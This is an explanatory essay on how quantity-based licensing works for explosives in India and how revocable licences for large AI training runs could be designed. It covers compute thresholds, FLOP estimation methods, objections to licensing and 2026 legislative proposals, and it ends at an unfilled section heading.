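# Licensing by quantity: how permits for hazardous materials work, and how revocable licences for large AI training runs could be designed

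## What a quantity licence is, and what one for compute would be

A quantity licence is official permission to make, hold or use something hazardous, where the amount determines whether a person needs permission or who must grant it. Many countries license explosives, toxic chemicals and radioactive material this way, and the authority that grants such a licence can usually suspend or revoke it. Some people have proposed the same tool for artificial intelligence. A developer would need a revocable licence to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or "compute".

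### The parts of the machinery

India's Explosives Rules, 2008 make a good specimen because the numbers are so few. The regulator is the Petroleum and Explosives Safety Organisation (PESO), and PESO's *Guidelines for Issuing Licenses/Approvals/Certificates under Explosives Rules, 2008* give three tiers, or bands of quantity, for anyone making fireworks or gunpowder:

- Up to 15 kg at any one time, the District Magistrate (the chief government officer of a district) grants the licence.
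- Above 15 kg and up to 500 kg, the Controller of Explosives, a specialist official, grants it.
- Above 500 kg, the decision belongs to the Chief Controller of Explosives, or to a Controller whom the Chief Controller has authorised.

The tiers here are based on the weight of fireworks, gunpowder or both "at any one time". A workshop with 10 kg of each presumably has 20 kg and belongs in the middle tier, so the wording includes an aggregation rule, meaning a rule about which separate amounts to add together. The tiers also depend on stock rather than output. A workshop that made 14 kg a day and shipped it every evening would make 4,200 kg in a 300-day year and stay in the bottom tier. The Indian rules limit flow separately. According to PESO's *Frequently Asked Questions under Explosives Rules, 2008*, a licence also limits how much the holder may buy in a month.

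The 15 kg and 500 kg thresholds are slightly unusual, because a threshold quantity normally marks the point at which a legal duty begins. In India a manufacturer of explosives needs a licence however little it makes, so crossing either threshold only moves the decision up to a more specialised official. However, an established research laboratory making small amounts needs only the Chief Controller's permission, not a licence, and the rules do not apply at all to the armed forces or the space agency. Proposals for licensing compute usually use the ordinary sort of threshold, below which no permission is needed.

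The Indian rules sort explosives by class before quantity. The Chief Controller or an authorised Controller decides on liquid-oxygen explosives and most high explosives, whatever the amount. Amounts in kilograms are comparable only within a class of material.

The official who decides is the licensing authority, and the parent statute limits what that official can do with an application. Under the text in India Code's *The Explosives Act, 1884*, the authority "shall" grant a manufacturing licence to an applicant who has the technical know-how or employs people who have it. The authority must refuse if the law prohibits the explosive, if the applicant is unfit, or if public safety makes refusal necessary, and must record its reasons in writing. A qualified applicant therefore has something close to a right to the licence, with a wide exception for public safety. (The Act is old, and KNN India's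 *Government Proposes Repeal Of 141-Year-Old Explosives Act* (2025) reported a plan to replace it. It was still in use in July 2026, when the government relied on it to make DPIIT's *Ammonium Nitrate (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026).)

Conditions govern the holder's daily operations, and the authority can add its own to the standard ones. PESO's guidelines say that the limits on explosives and workers in each process building should be as low as the process permits. In "essential and unavoidable circumstances", a holder may exceed the licensed storage capacity by up to a third for at most 15 days, so a store licensed for 3,000 kg could temporarily hold 4,000 kg.

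The applicant gets the plans approved, builds the factory and receives a licence, but the licence takes effect only after an officer has compared the finished premises with the approved plan and endorsed the licence. It covers only the plant, and each new product needs a separate authorisation, which matters for the comparison with AI. According to PESO, the factory cannot sell a new explosive until the Chief Controller has authorised it, after approval of its composition, a laboratory trial, tests at a government station and a field trial in a mine or quarry.

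Both PESO's staff and police officers of sub-inspector rank or above have powers of entry for later inspections. The Act provides for rules that let officers enter licensed places and places where they suspect unlicensed work, and seize or destroy what they find.

Finally, an authority can suspend a licence temporarily or revoke it permanently. The grounds in India Code's text include a breach of any condition, false information in the application, and public safety. The authority may act on these grounds but does not have to. Its order stays in force during an appeal unless the appeal body directs otherwise. The central government can also suspend or revoke every explosives licence in the country at once, and nobody can appeal against that. Someone who loses a licence for breaking the rules may not make or sell explosives for five years.

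Licences also expire. New licences for making and storing explosives used to last up to five years, and Lexplosion's *DPIIT notifies Explosives (Amendment) Rules, 2025, effective 1st May 2025* describes their extension to ten. With a longer term, the holder has to apply for renewal less often.

### From notification to ban

A licence is one of several tools a legislature could choose. There is no single official ranking, but most of these tools fit into four levels of increasing strictness: notification, registration, licence and ban. For example, a legislature could apply any of the four to a workshop owner who wants to keep 300 kg of gunpowder.

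Under a notification rule, the owner tells the authority and carries on without waiting for an answer. The state learns who has what and where, which is enough to plan for a fire or send an inspector. Registration adds a list, and only people on it may do the work. An official can return an incomplete form or strike off an owner who breaks the rules, but does not normally judge whether a particular workshop in a particular place should have gunpowder at all. Under a licensing rule, the official makes that judgement before any gunpowder arrives, and can refuse the application or approve it with conditions written for that site. Under a ban, there is no permit to apply for, so the official has no discretion either.

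In practice the categories overlap. Registration with demanding entry criteria is effectively a licence, and a notification law that makes the owner wait 90 days for a possible objection comes close to one. A fairly reliable way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the authority does nothing. Work can go ahead under notification but not under a licence, so a slow or understaffed authority is a problem for the neighbours in the first case and for the applicant in the second. A licensing law can use both defaults at different stages. In India, a holder who applies for renewal on time keeps the licence until the authority communicates a refusal, so delay at that stage favours the holder.

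One section of the Explosives Act lets the government forbid the manufacture, possession or sale of explosives without a licence, and the next lets it ban any explosive it considers too dangerous. Both kinds of control can apply to the same trade. For the Diwali festival of 2026, India's Supreme Court prohibited the manufacture and sale of joined firecrackers, and of any containing barium, in the region around Delhi. Down To Earth's *Daily Court Digest* (2026) reports that the same order let certified manufacturers make approved "green" crackers for five days, with a code on every box giving details that included the licence. A manufacturer that sold the codes could have its licence cancelled.

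### What a compute licence would measure

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn an input into an output. Training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers so that the model predicts its training data better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. When training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

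FLOP/s, with a slash, is the number of operations that hardware performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. A developer with 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, has a total of 10^19 FLOP/s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. With twice as many chips, the run would take 58 days and use the same amount of compute.

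A FLOP count is a running total of the operations in a training run, so it can only rise. FLOP/s measures what a stock of chips can do, whether or not anyone is using it, which makes it closer to the Indian measure of "kilograms at any one time", though neither unit matches that measure exactly. Most proposals nonetheless count FLOP, because they target the finished model rather than the data centre.

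The proposals concern frontier training runs, which are the runs that produce frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "foundation model" for a general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and compute to produce, and "frontier model" for the most capable of these. A frontier training run uses an enormous amount of compute over weeks or months, usually on a single supercomputer. Each request to the finished model takes very little compute, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed what training took.

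This concentration is a large part of why people compare compute with explosives. A frontier run needs specialised chips, which are expensive and can be counted. The developer has to plan the run, so it has an estimate of the FLOP before the run begins, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Because such runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists all these reasons for using compute as a legal trigger, and most of them apply to gunpowder too.

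The other attraction of a licence is that it comes before the act, and with AI there is an argument that afterwards may be too late. During the development of GPT-3, an early language model from the company OpenAI, the smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities can arrive in the same way, an authority that waits for the finished model may find out about them only once the weights exist and someone can copy them. Some researchers are sceptical of such jumps and think they come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. The article argues that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. If the sceptics are right and developers can forecast most abilities from smaller runs, the case for requiring permission before training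 is weaker, and requiring it before release might be enough.

Under a compute licence roughly on the Indian pattern, a developer would calculate a planned run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their sustained speed and the running time, and would apply for a licence if the result was over the threshold. The licensing authority would examine the developer's competence and precautions and attach conditions, perhaps on security or on testing partway through. Someone would inspect the data centre before the run started. If the developer broke a condition, the authority could suspend the licence, and the run would have to stop. This process corresponds to the licence for the factory. Permission to release the model would correspond to the second gate, the authorisation of the product, and a legislature could adopt either one without the other.

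An apparent weakness in the comparison is that gunpowder is itself the hazard, while compute is only a rough proxy for what a model might be able to do. For that reason, the article recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A licence could work this way, but the decision to grant it would depend mainly on the examination rather than the amount of compute.

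The other weakness is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Fifteen kilograms of gunpowder do the same damage every year, but a given amount of compute achieves more as algorithms improve. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have effectively doubled developers' compute budgets every nine months. If that rate held, a run of 10^26 FLOP three years after a law took effect would achieve what had needed sixteen times as much compute when the law began. The compute used to train notable models also grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more runs, and the models trained just below it would become steadily more capable.

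### The law in December 2026

Compute thresholds already trigger duties in several places, including the European Union and California, but these are lesser duties: reporting, testing and publishing safety plans. The first such threshold, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, triggered reporting, but President Trump has since revoked the order. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states with frontier safety laws. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers publish information, report incidents and submit to outside review. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes both that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

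A Senate draft goes further and would let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. As described, this is a blocking power rather than a licence, because a model could go ahead unless the government stepped in. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what form any AI legislation will now take.

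Probably no jurisdiction requires a licence to train a model above a compute threshold, though such a rule could have been missed, especially in a country whose AI rules get little outside coverage.

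## Deciding whether to require a licence at all

The first legislature to license large training runs would have to justify requiring developers to get permission before anyone has been harmed. Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and "could take that license away", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

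In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues described licensing as the strictest of three ways to enforce safety standards, after voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that can fine developers. A licence could cover wide release, development, or both. They argued that licensing release alone might come too late, because someone could steal the model first, companies use models internally and in small trials before launch, and a company might never release a model that it uses to produce, say, inventions. They pointed to American aviation rules, which require a special certificate even to test experimental aircraft. But they thought that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities, where other tools looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 might be excessive.

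### The case for permission in advance

The case for requiring a licence assumes that some possible harms are too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, that the developer knows more than the state does, and that officials can find the activity before it finishes.

Suppose a gunpowder workshop worth $100,000 could do $5 million of damage to the street around it. If the workshop is all the owner has, a lawsuit would recover at most 2% of the damage, so the threat of one gives the owner too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could pay for the buildings, but it couldn't really compensate for deaths. An opinion piece in Common Dreams in autumn 2026 made a similar argument about AI, that insurance, bonds and compensation funds only work for harms that someone can pay for afterwards, which excludes catastrophes.

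Whether a developer could pay for the harm it caused depends on how large the harm is. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier developers introduced in July, "catastrophic risk" starts at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The Common Dreams piece cites a planned stock market valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so the company could presumably pay for $1 billion of property damage. The premise that a developer couldn't pay therefore concerns far worse events, such as an engineered pandemic, and people disagree a lot about how likely AI is to contribute to one.

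AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies often treat fines as a routine budgeted expense, whereas a drug company cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it. Some penalties in the FRONTIER Act look small enough to be treated this way. A large developer that trained a frontier model without filing the required statement would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. To count as large, it must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so a year's penalty is at most about 1% of its average annual AI spending. Penalties for breaching the bill's transparency duties are higher, at up to $1 million a day. This is more an argument against small penalties than for licences, because a legislature could set bigger fines.

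A gunpowder maker knows more than the District Magistrate about what is in the shed, but an inspector with scales can close much of that gap in an afternoon. The gap between AI developers and regulators is wider. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, while many details that matter for safety are confidential and take an expert to interpret.

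A licence can narrow the gap by making the applicant produce the evidence. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) study approval regulation, where a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. The regulator's standard is probably higher than the firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. The firm will also want approval for its future products, which gives it a reason to behave well with the current one.

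Nobody can test a model before it is trained, and even the developer doesn't know for certain what a training run will produce. The developer does know how well it guards its weights, which staff have access and what its smaller models could do. A training licence would have to be based mostly on that information, while a release licence could be based on tests of the actual model.

The last premise holds better for AI than for gunpowder. Ten kilograms of gunpowder fits in a cupboard, where a police officer could easily miss it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a regulator of frontier training would need to watch only five to ten companies. Many steps in making the chips involve one to three firms worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control. Belfield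 describes a possible run in 2030 that would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. Such runs also take months, which leaves time to stop one. This all assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute in one place. Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms, or in spreading training across many sites, would make the case much weaker.

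### Objections and replies

Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists, combined several of the objections in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They expected licensing to leave only a few companies able to build the best models. Thousands of apps would then depend on the same model and share its security flaws. Employers who screened applicants with that model might all reject the same person. Those few companies would also have great influence over what people can say to a chatbot and what opinions they hear back.

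They also described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or the officials meant to control it. Companies can do this by shaping the law at the start, or it can happen slowly if a regulator has too few experts of its own and comes to rely on the industry's. Anderljung and colleagues shared the worry about slow capture. They suggested independent expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, rotation of roles within the regulator, and a waiting period before its staff can work for the companies. There is also some evidence for the worry about companies shaping the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed framework specifies the overriding of state laws far more fully than measurement methods, thresholds or assessors.

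The objection that licensing would concentrate the industry seems to hold, at least in part. The usual reply is that a high threshold spares universities and most start-ups, and that compliance costs little next to a frontier run. This reply is weaker for a company trying to break into the frontier, because much of the cost of certification and audits is fixed, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million run and 0.5% to that of a $1 billion run. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller developers, which would help. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation is only feasible when an industry has few firms, so the regulator itself may have some reason to prefer a concentrated industry.

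Another objection is that a regulator can't judge risks that nobody knows how to measure. Drug regulators have a fairly good idea of which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a defined event, and trials produce enough cases for ordinary statistics. Carpenter and Ezell find nothing comparable for catastrophic risks from AI, where people can't put probabilities on many of the dangers and probably haven't imagined all of them. They mention that financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. The Cato Institute made the same objection to the US government's restrictions on released models in July 2026, complaining that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

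Carpenter and Ezell reply that regulators learn over time. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them after they had gone on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s, but did not require proof that a drug works until 1962, 56 years after the first law. They concede that the worst risks from AI might not allow for such gradual learning. A quicker approach is to base licences only on conditions an inspector can already check. Under Anderljung and colleagues' version, a developer would need adequate security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each run. An official can more or less verify these conditions today, although meeting them would not show that the finished model was safe.

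Either way, the state needs people to do the checking. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The FDA still struggles with follow-up despite decades of experience. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments to further study attached to its 2008 drug approvals.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, and that catching them would take increasingly intrusive surveillance of data centres as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by half about every 15 months. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in eight and a half years, or in five years if costs halved every nine months. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would gain "a few years" at most for any given level of ability, and these figures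 suggest that they were about right.

A few years could be worth having if people used them well, for example if software companies fixed vulnerabilities before attackers had a model able to find them. The claim that licensing is unenforceable is in some tension with the claim that it would crush competition. Both could be true if honest developers bore the burden of licensing and dishonest ones escaped it, which would be about the worst possible result.

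Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Before publication, a training licence applies to them as it does to anyone else in the country. After publication, nobody can recall the copies, so the licensing authority has little left to revoke.

A national licence doesn't bind foreign developers. The Common Dreams piece argues that countries solve such problems with treaties, as they did for nuclear weapons, and that the concentrated chip supply makes an AI treaty relatively easy to verify. It also reports that President Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI in September 2026, so such a treaty is hypothetical for now. Belfield would allow exports of the best chips only to countries with a certified licensing regime or something like it. Carpenter and Ezell offer a mildly hopeful precedent from drug regulation, where Europe's weaker rules moved towards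 America's stricter ones. That precedent may not carry over to AI, because model weights can be downloaded across borders without passing through customs as drugs must.

The remaining objection is that licensing would slow science. Anderljung and colleagues took this seriously, partly because it could burden safety research. Belfield replies that each leading company does only one or two frontier runs a year and already plans them carefully. Still, if the 25,000 chips in the previous section's example sat idle during a 60-day review, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the delay would cost $72 million. That is an upper limit, since the developer could use the chips for something else or apply earlier. The Common Dreams piece says that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them, but their survival doesn't show what they would have produced without licences.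 Carpenter and Ezell decline to judge whether approval regulation is efficient, even for medicines.

Most of these arguments date from 2023 and 2024, and several of the people who made them have since put their effort elsewhere. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) cites Narayanan and Kapoor as favouring stronger existing institutions over drastic intervention, on the view that AI is a "normal technology". Anderljung is one of the many co-authors of Brundage and colleagues, who recommend that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their security and their internal use of models. (Co-authorship did not mean agreeing with everything in it, and someone can want both audits and licences.)

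Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) explains that Guha and colleagues, who wrote the best-known legal critique, preferred incident reporting and third-party audits from the beginning. Congress has mostly drafted bills along those lines. The FRONTIER Act includes both, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes another 2026 draft that relies on private audits after training and gives no agency a veto. Approval in advance still has supporters, including Anthropic, which proposed a testing regime in 2026 modelled on aircraft regulation.

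### Regulating the company instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes the main alternative to licensing runs or models, which is to regulate the large companies at the frontier, whatever they are training. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

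Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does next, so regulating the product makes sense. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and American law regulates banks largely as firms. In AI, attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and a company may use one flawed model to build or monitor others. Some dangers don't come from a model at all, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the company's internal safety systems.

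The main advantage of a trigger based on a company's spending is that the law would need less rewriting as the technology changes. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and does better when given more time. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a law with that threshold would not have covered it. A spending trigger high enough to exempt start-ups would still cover a company of OpenAI's size. Officials would also not have to decide when a modified model counts as new. The company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and separately whenever it made a decision likely to increase them substantially.

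Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme determines whom to regulate, but not how strictly. They take no position on the duties, which could range from publishing information to the site licences and constant inspections used for nuclear power. The scheme is compatible with licensing a company, as banks are licensed. They oppose making regulation depend entirely on the properties of a single model.

A company could try to evade a spending trigger by splitting into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be easy to spot. But they say they have no very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to many firms behind the frontier.

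The sample clause could miss a newcomer with one large run. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company could do seven such runs in a year, or one run seven times as large, and still spend less than $1 billion on compute. If it had few other costs, it would stay outside the regime.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a legislature could combine the triggers, so that the law would cover any company that had trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act does something like this. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, must report incidents and publish information on release. Only a "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and register. To count as large, a developer must have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion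 in AI spending over the past 36 months. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on one run and sold nothing would therefore be exempt from these additional duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, credits the spending test with catching laboratories that have modest revenue and enormous spending, but the test catches them only if their revenue is above $50 million. Dropping the revenue test would bring in the $2 billion start-up, though not the one that spent $140 million.

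Even the bill's heavier duties on developers do not amount to a licence requirement. A large developer must file a statement and pay a fee before training a frontier model, but the registration provisions give officials no general power to refuse the filing. The bill requires licences only for the independent organisations that would assess the very largest developers.

### A test for choosing

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs, including an identifiable product, known firms, measurable risks and activity that officials can observe. Together with the three premises, these suggest some questions that a legislature could ask about any hazardous activity:

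1. Would any precautions make it acceptable? If not, a ban is the right tool, as with the barium firecrackers around Delhi.
2. Could whoever causes the worst plausible accident pay for it, with insurance if necessary? If so, liability may be enough, and it leaves people free to find the cheapest way of being careful.
3. Can officials find the activity, and the person responsible, before the harm happens? If they can't, a licence mostly binds people who would have been careful anyway. It may be better to control the ingredients, or to protect the likely victims.
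4. Can an official tell a good application from a bad one with what people know today? If not, reporting duties and audits should come first, because they help officials find out.
5. Are the applications few enough, and the harm from waiting small enough, for officials to examine each one properly? If not, notification or registration is more realistic.

A licence makes sense when precautions matter, the possible harm is more than anyone could pay for, and officials can find the activity, judge it and keep up with the applications. Gunpowder manufacture meets these conditions fairly well, though small illegal workshops are hard to find. Frontier AI training is easy to find for now and involves few applicants. Whether it could cause more harm than anyone could pay for depends on how seriously one takes the worst scenarios.

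The fourth question is the hard one for AI, and the answer depends on what the official has to judge. An official can assess a developer's security and competence before a run, so a licence that covers only these is already defensible to anyone who finds the worst scenarios plausible. Nobody can yet assess the dangers of an untrained model with much confidence, so audits and incident reports seem better suited to those dangers until the tests improve.

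## Choosing what to measure

A legislature that decides to require a licence must next decide which quantity to measure. For toxic chemicals, it is usually the mass of a named substance. Each substance or class of substances has its own threshold, because a leak of one tonne of chlorine can kill people streets away, while a leak of the same mass of diesel almost certainly won't.

For explosives, many countries count the net explosive mass, which leaves out casings and packaging. A 10 kg box of fireworks might contain 3 kg of explosive. If the law counted all 10 kg, a maker could legally keep more explosive by switching to thinner cardboard.

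Mass is a poor measure of how dangerous radioactive material is. A gram of cobalt-60, which hospitals and factories use as a radiation source, undergoes about 42 trillion decays per second, while a gram of uranium-238, the most common kind of uranium, undergoes about 12,400. Regulators therefore measure radioactive material by its activity, in becquerels (decays per second). They still need separate thresholds for different isotopes, because some decays do more harm than others.

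A good unit tracks harm, is possible for an outsider to check, and is hard for the holder to disguise. Net explosive mass does well on all three. Eight times as much explosive produces a given blast pressure at about twice the distance, so an official can use the mass to calculate a safe distance from the nearest house. An inspector can check the mass with a scale, and although the owner could hide some of the stock in another shed, they can't make it weigh less.

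### Four candidates for compute

The simplest unit for AI would be the number of chips at a site, which an inspector can count, but chips differ greatly in speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Meta trained its later model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of the newer H100s. An H100 has a theoretical peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit number format, against about 3.1 × 10^14 for an A100, so Meta's chips had about twice the combined theoretical peak even though there were fewer of them. A threshold in chips would need a conversion table, which someone would have to update for every new product.

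Adding up the chips' speeds to get the FLOP/s of the whole cluster solves that problem. President Biden's executive order used this measure alongside training compute, and required reporting of clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Inspectors can examine a cluster before, during and after a run, and Erben and colleagues mention satellite images and energy tracking as ways to find undeclared ones. But a developer could avoid the threshold by using a smaller cluster for longer, and a large cluster that only answered chatbot users would need a licence. The law would also have to specify a number format, since an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

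A law could measure single training runs in money, the unit Ball and Ramakrishnan chose for regulating whole companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, half the $140 million in the earlier example, mostly because it assumes faster chips. At its price of $1.80 per chip-hour, each chip would have to sustain about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is optimistic for an H100. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments, and a law would have to specify whether those count. A developer that rented chips from its parent company could more or less choose the price. Compute also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year in the estimate that Erben and colleagues use, so a fixed sum would buy about four and a half times as much after five years.

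Total FLOP is harder to observe than the other three, but the developer can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Heim and Koessler point out that, with a given training method, fewer operations generally mean a less capable model. Counting only floating-point operations, as the EU's AI Act does, may leave a loophole, whereas Biden's order counted "integer or floating-point operations". Some experimental models replace most of their multiplications with much simpler arithmetic, and a developer that trained a large model this way might argue that it had used hardly any FLOP in the legal sense. Heim and Koessler recommend counting operations of every kind, which seems sensible.

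### Two ways to count a training run

An official can calculate the FLOP of a run from the model or from the hardware.

The first method starts with a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. To process it, the model multiplies each of its parameters (mostly the weights) by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This costs about twice as much, or four operations per parameter, so the total is six:

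training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. Erben and colleagues report a fuller calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula's result is only about 6% too low.

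The second method, as in the earlier calculation, multiplies the number of chips by their sustained speed and the running time. A chip's sustained speed is its peak speed times its utilisation, the share of that peak it achieves. For language models, utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and reaches 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

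For the first method, the official needs the number of parameters and tokens, which developers may regard as trade secrets. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. For the second, the official needs the number and type of chips, the number format, the running time and the utilisation. Most of this is less sensitive, and a company that rents out the chips could confirm much of it. Utilisation is a problem, because an official who knew everything else about the 29-day run could only say that it used between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

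The model-based formula can severely undercount compute if training involves more than reading a fixed body of text. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move about 10^11. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. The hardware method would include all of it, but the official couldn't tell from the total how much compute each activity had used.

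For more ordinary runs, the methods agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by an average factor of 1.4 across 23 models. They cite earlier work that puts the maximum at about two, although the spread in their own data suggests that the difference may have been larger for a few models.

A discrepancy of a factor of two would be unacceptable in a gunpowder store. It hardly matters for identifying the few developers at the frontier, because it equals only about half a year's growth at the rate given earlier. But it matters for a licence with a fixed threshold, because a developer just below the threshold needs to know whether starting the run would be an offence.

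Suppose the hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the model method gives 0.85 × 10^26, and the threshold is 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates and taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. That comes to 1.01 × 10^26, so the developer needs a licence. The annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which comes to 0.995 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. Either mean would be reasonable, but a licensing law would have to specify which to use.

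The AI Act's regulator instead accepts a margin of error. According to PPC Land, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method, provided that the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could then honestly declare 8 × 10^25 for a run that used slightly more than 10^26. A licensing law with the same margin could require anyone who expects to use more than about 7.7 × 10^25 to apply, which would remove most of the temptation to round down.

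### A store can be weighed, a training run can't

An inspector can weigh the gunpowder in a store, but training compute is used up as the run proceeds, so there is no stock to measure. The quantity declared before a run is therefore a forecast, and any figure given afterwards has to be reconstructed from logs and bills.

Erben and colleagues think developers have high-confidence forecasts from about two weeks before the main run, when they have committed the hardware and settled the configuration. An authority that wanted two months to examine an application would have to work from a rougher forecast, and might need the developer to report any large change.

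A more basic difference is that explosives stop being dangerous once a quarry has used them, whereas most of the danger from compute begins after it has been used, because the hazard is the trained model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. If Meta had trained the same model on a tenth of the text, the file would be the same size, but the training compute would have been 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who found the file could test the model and guess how much compute was used, but couldn't read the amount off the file.

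A workshop can get back below its threshold by selling some gunpowder, and cobalt-60 loses half its activity every 5.3 years. But the compute used to train a model never falls, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP keeps that total even after newer methods have made the model ordinary. A law that attached continuing duties to the total would need some way to release old models from them.

The nearest parallel among hazardous materials may be a nuclear reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes very roughly a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so inspectors can estimate the plutonium from the operating record. They can then check the estimate by measuring the plutonium itself. The equivalent check for an AI model is to test what it can do, but the methods for doing that are much less settled than those for measuring plutonium.

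A FLOP threshold suits a licence for training a model. Suspending that licence after the run ends has no effect on the finished model, so any conditions on storing, copying or using it have to apply to the weights.

### How well compute predicts capability and risk

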